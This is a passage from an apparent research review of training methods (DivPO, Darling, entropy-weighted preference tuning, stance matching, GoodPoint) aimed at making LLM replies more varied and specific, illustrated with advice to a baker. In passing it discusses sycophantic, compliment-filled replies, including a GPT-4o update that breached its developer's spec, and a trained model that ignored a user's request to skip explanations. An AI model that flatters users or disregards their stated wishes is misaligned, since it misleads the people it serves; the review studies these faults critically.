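An instruction can also point to part of the user's message, for example "Quote the figure your advice depends on most, then ask for the one fact you still need." A reply that follows it can't consist only of compliments. The closest measured result comes from Shaikh and colleagues, who instructed GPT-3.5 to ask and acknowledge with care. This improved the timing of its follow-up questions but made it ask far more of them than people did.

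None of these experiments tested an instruction to quote the user. A quotation makes a reply look specific, but the advice after it may not depend on the words quoted. A reply to the baker could quote "about a third of Saturday's" and then list the usual factors. Changing that figure in the baker's message would show whether the advice depends on it.

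## Changes to training

Changes to training can stop good answers from becoming so rare that sampling or prompting can't recover them. Researchers have tried selecting different pairs of replies for preference tuning, changing the quantity that training maximises, and using different examples. Most of this work aims to make replies more varied, and much less aims to make them more specific.

### Selecting unusual pairs

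When developers apply DPO to a model's own replies, they usually contrast the highest-reward reply with the lowest-reward one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only this selection. Its method, DivPO, has four steps.

1. The model writes many replies to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. A program forms a top group of replies near the highest score and a bottom group near the lowest. A setting called ρ fixes how near, as a percentage of the gap between the two scores.
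3. The program takes the most unusual reply in the top group as the preferred one, and the least unusual reply in the bottom group as the rejected one.
4. Ordinary DPO trains the model on these pairs.

DivPO can count a reply as unusual if the model rarely writes it, if it has rare words, or if a language model picks it out as different. Suppose replies to the baker who is thinking of closing on Mondays score between 0 and 10, and ρ is 30%, so the top group starts at 7. Ordinary DPO would train the model toward a compliment that scores 10, while DivPO would train it toward a question about wages that scores 7.5, if that were the most unusual reply in the group. If an eccentric compliment were the most unusual, DivPO would train the model toward that instead.

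In one test, a Llama model had to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and a job. Lanchantin and colleagues counted the different names, cities and jobs as a share of all valid outputs. The average share was 8.5% after DPO on fresh replies and 54.1% after DivPO. (The paper's summary calls this "45.6% more diverse", but the gap is 45.6 percentage points, a more than sixfold increase.)

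In another test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their reward was 6.4% lower. When the original Llama model turned the lists into full stories, those based on DivPO's lists had only 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and their reward was 2% lower. DivPO had trained the model only to write the lists, so the results don't show how well it would work on whole stories.

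### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, changed the objective instead. They start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(π, π₀) = H(π, π₀) − H(π).

H(π) is the entropy of the trained model, which is higher when its replies are more spread out. H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the reference model finds those replies unlikely. Ordinary preference tuning gives both the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight, α, and maximise

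average reward + α H(π) − β H(π, π₀).

The best solution is then

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(β/α) exp(r(x, y)/α).

Setting α equal to β gives the usual solution. Raising only α reduces the effect of small reward gaps without tying the model more closely to the reference. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 80% of raters prefer one reply and 20% prefer another. If both replies are equally likely under the reference model and α and β are both 0.1, the trained model gives the majority's reply more than 99.99% of the time.

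| α | Share of replies that match the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF or DPO) | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 1 | 80% |

Matching the raters isn't always desirable. In the preference data from Slocum and colleagues' chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably noise. If a fifth of raters choose the compliments to the baker because they aren't paying attention, a model that matches them will write compliments a fifth of the time. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between the usual value and 1.

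Increasing α has the same effect as raising the temperature of whole replies rather than single tokens. The ranking of replies stays the same, so the best reply is still the most likely. When the team asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a token temperature of 1.4, one story broke down into fragments of computer code. The new method varied the names, and its stories stayed mostly readable.

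The team paired three measures of diversity with three of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO at higher temperatures in all nine combinations, and beat every sampling method they tried, including min-p, in six. It also beat ordinary DPO by 10% on the hardest school maths problems, with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, because the most likely method for solving them is usually the right one.

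### Rewarding difference along with quality

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put variety into the reward itself. Their method, Darling, samples eight replies to a prompt and uses a trained classifier to decide which of them mean the same thing. Each reply then earns

quality score × share of the other replies that differ from it in meaning.

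Suppose six of the eight replies to the baker are compliments, one is a question about wages, and one is nonsense. The nonsense has a quality score of 0.1, and the other seven replies each score 0.8. Each compliment differs from two of the other seven replies, so its reward falls to 0.8 × 2/7 = 0.23. The question differs from all seven, so its reward stays at 0.8. The average reward is 0.28, so training makes the question more likely and the compliments less likely. If the reward were the quality score alone, the average would be 0.71, and training would reinforce the compliments too.

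Multiplying the two scores keeps nonsense from gaining much by being different. But an empty reply with a distinct meaning, such as "Trust your instincts", would keep its full score, as the wages question does.

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared Darling with DivPO and with ordinary GRPO, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4o compared each model's replies with a fixed set of replies.

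| Further training | Win rate | Different answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Darling avoided GRPO's loss of variety and still won more comparisons. On a model with 70 billion parameters, GRPO reduced the number of different answers from 2.95 to 2.31, while Darling raised it to 4.26. The variety figures may overstate Darling's advantage, because the classifier that rewarded different answers in training learned from the same human labels as the classifier used in the test. The shared labels can't explain Darling's higher win rates, which come from a separate judge.

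Darling's classifier supplies the grouping by meaning that the inverse-probability correction would need for conversation, but its mistakes become part of the reward.

### Losing the ability to take another view

A narrow default answer would matter less if users could easily get a different one by asking. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training also removes this option. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. They trained models towards one side, then told them to answer from each side in turn. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

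Before training, Llama 3.1 was steerable on 88% of new questions. After supervised fine-tuning towards one side, it favoured that side by default on every question and was steerable on only 0.9%. It also became worse at recognising which answer matched a described view. The share of questions it answered correctly for both sides fell from 76% to 11%.

The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words than when it chose between two options. A judge rated how well its answers followed an instruction to take the opposing view, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the model could usually still argue for a view it would no longer choose.

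Further training on the recognition task alone, with no instructions to adopt a view, raised steerability to 95%. The model still favoured the trained side by default on 90% of questions. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks. On political survey questions, one-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%, which also weakens the evidence for a link between the two abilities.

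These experiments are deliberately artificial. Developers train real assistants on many goals at once, and Dierking and colleagues say their setup isn't meant to describe deployed models. The experiments show what a one-sided signal can do, but not how often ordinary preference data is that one-sided.

### Setting how often each view appears

Dierking and colleagues also propose stance-distribution matching, which lets a developer choose how often each view should appear. Training maximises the usual reward minus the KL penalty, with a further penalty when the mix of views differs from the target. If p(s) is the share that ordinary RLHF would give to view s and q(s) is the target share, the ideal result is

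p*(s) ∝ p(s)^(1−a) q(s)^a,

where a runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the weight of the new penalty. Suppose RLHF would tell 95% of bakers to close on Mondays and 5% to stay open, and the developer wants an even split. With a at 0.5, the shares become 81% and 19%. With a at 0.9, they become 57% and 43%.

The formula changes only how often each view appears. Replies that express the same view keep the relative probabilities that RLHF gave them. If nine in ten of the replies in favour of closing are vague, nine in ten will still be vague after the correction.

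A language model places each sampled reply on a seven-point scale between two opposing views. Training then pools these ratings over many questions and compares them with the target. The trained model could therefore meet the target by always telling bakers to close and florists to stay open, even though a baker who asked ten times would get the same advice each time.

The two trial runs were promising but small. In one, the model's average probability for the rewarded side of a disagreement rose from 43% to 97%. On a second disagreement, the KL divergence between its views and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because the reward pushed many of the same answers towards one side.

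### Fine-tuning on people's answers

Training for more variety assumes that a model has too little. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* shows that some models have too much, and that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can correct both faults. It measures variety by the chance that two independent answers match:

C = Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. If people split evenly between two answers, two of them match 50% of the time. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time matches itself 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The ratio of the two figures is 1.64, and any ratio above 1 means that the model is less varied than people.

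The study fine-tuned four small assistants on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. The model that started closest to that level became much too uniform, with a ratio of 2.22 on one survey, before it recovered.

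The study also compared the structure of programs written by models and by people. Two Qwen models had the opposite fault, with more variety than people, while two Gemma models had less. Fine-tuning on people's programs moved all four towards the human level.

A mathematical bound helps to explain why this works in both directions. If p is the distribution of people's answers and q is the model's, then

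|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p, q).

For example, if the divergence is 0.01, the two chances of a match can differ by at most 0.1, so a model that imitates people closely enough must be about as varied as they are. But a model can be as varied as people without imitating them closely. One that disagrees with a statement 80% of the time is exactly as varied as a population that agrees with it 80% of the time.

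This result fits the evidence from Olmo 3, where diversity recovered when the range of training examples was broader. The result is harder to apply to advice because developers would need many people's answers to similar questions. The model would also learn to give generic answers as often as those people did.

### Learning from authors' responses

The most relevant work on specificity is about feedback for research papers. In *GoodPoint*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) used authors' responses to reviewers as a training signal. They collected about 19,000 papers from ICLR and had GPT-4.1 split the review discussions into separate comments. A comment counted as successful if the authors agreed with it and promised to revise the paper or address the point in future work.

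The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open assistant with eight billion parameters, on successful comments. They then applied DPO to two kinds of pairs. The first kind paired comments that authors had accepted with comments they had rejected. The second paired a good comment with a version that a language model had damaged in one of five ways, such as removing every detail of the paper so that the comment would suit any paper in the field. Training on these damaged pairs teaches the assistant something very close to the substitution test. Bharadwaj and colleagues used similar pairs to repair reward models, but here the pairs are used to train the assistant directly.

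The generic versions were also the hardest for an LLM judge to identify. It read the rewritten comments and correctly named the fault in 62% of the generic ones and in more than 94% of each other kind. Mun and colleagues discarded the examples it got wrong.

Before this training, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size gave bland, general feedback. Thirteen researchers rated comments on their own papers. The comparison included Google's larger Gemini 3 Flash but not the Llama model.

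| Model | Specificity | Helpfulness | Comments that authors found valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.89 | 2.25 | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after GoodPoint | 3.50 | 2.77 | 58.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.42 | 3.40 | 72.3% |

GoodPoint's gains in specificity and helpfulness were statistically significant, but its gain in validity was not. In a larger automatic test on 1,198 papers, GoodPoint raised the small model's predicted share of successful comments from 8.0% to 14.7%. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model without this training, scored 37.9%, and its comments were also more specific.

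Most of the gain in the automatic evaluation came from DPO, since fine-tuning on good comments alone reached only 9.2%. After fine-tuning alone, the useful points that human reviewers hadn't made were mostly requests for experiments on more datasets, which GPT-4 also overused in its reviews. After DPO, these points covered a wider range of topics. Because Mun and colleagues trained on all the pairs together, we can't tell how much the pairs with generic comments contributed.

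Authors' responses to reviews are useful because the people who received the feedback say whether it applied to their work. They are an imperfect guide, since authors who want their paper accepted have a reason to agree with reviewers. An assistant that advises bakers would need a similar signal, such as whether the baker worked out Monday's costs after reading the reply.

### Written rules for assistants

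Developers also write rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. According to *SpecEval* (2025), Anthropic trains its models using a "constitution" of principles, while OpenAI maintains a detailed specification of behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of that specification, describes the default style as warm, empathetic and helpful. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* reported that, as part of the same effort, the company wanted its models to act like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

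That wording applies to the compliments in the reply to the baker, but not directly to the reply's vagueness. An assistant could drop "What a thoughtful question!" and still answer that there are many factors to consider.

A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* notes that the sycophantic GPT-4o update went against OpenAI's own specification. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* acknowledges that the company's production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Developers still have to teach the model the rules through training examples and rewards.

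### Variety and the user's details

There is only scattered evidence on whether the methods that increase variety also make replies use more of what the user wrote. DivPO's invented people can't show this, because the prompt was the same every time. Its task with story titles is more informative. For "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, led by "witness", "global" and "vigilant", while DivPO's lists contained 58. Some of the added words suit the title, such as "farsighted", but "amulet", "ennui" and "renaissance" would fit many other stories. The reward model gave both sets the same average score, so it didn't penalise the looser connection. This is a single example, but it shows that a search for unusual words can produce words less closely related to the prompt.

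An example from Li, Zhang and colleagues is more encouraging. A user shopping online for a leather wallet asked for one shop to try first, without the reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" all four times, which would suit someone shopping for almost anything. After training with Darling, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, and mentioned leather quality, card slots and warranties. These replies are much more specific to wallets. But all four included the long explanations the user had asked to skip, while the earlier replies had only the shop's name.

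Darling's reward may have helped here because specific answers are often uncommon. If most replies to a prompt are stock phrases, a reply that uses the user's details will differ from them and get a higher reward. Once most replies are specific, the same reward could favour a stock phrase because it is different.

Dierking and colleagues' recognition training shows that a model can respond to what a user asks for without having varied defaults. But an explicit instruction is much easier to use than a detail like the baker's Monday takings, because the model doesn't have to work out that the instruction matters.

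Stance-distribution matching is mainly meant to control the mix of views, but it also includes a more direct measure against generic replies. The judge that rates each sampled reply can mark it as generic if it only surveys when each view applies, or says "it depends on the context" without engaging with the situation described. The judge scores these replies lower than any real answer, whichever side that answer takes. The published results show how the mix of views changed, but not whether generic replies became rarer.
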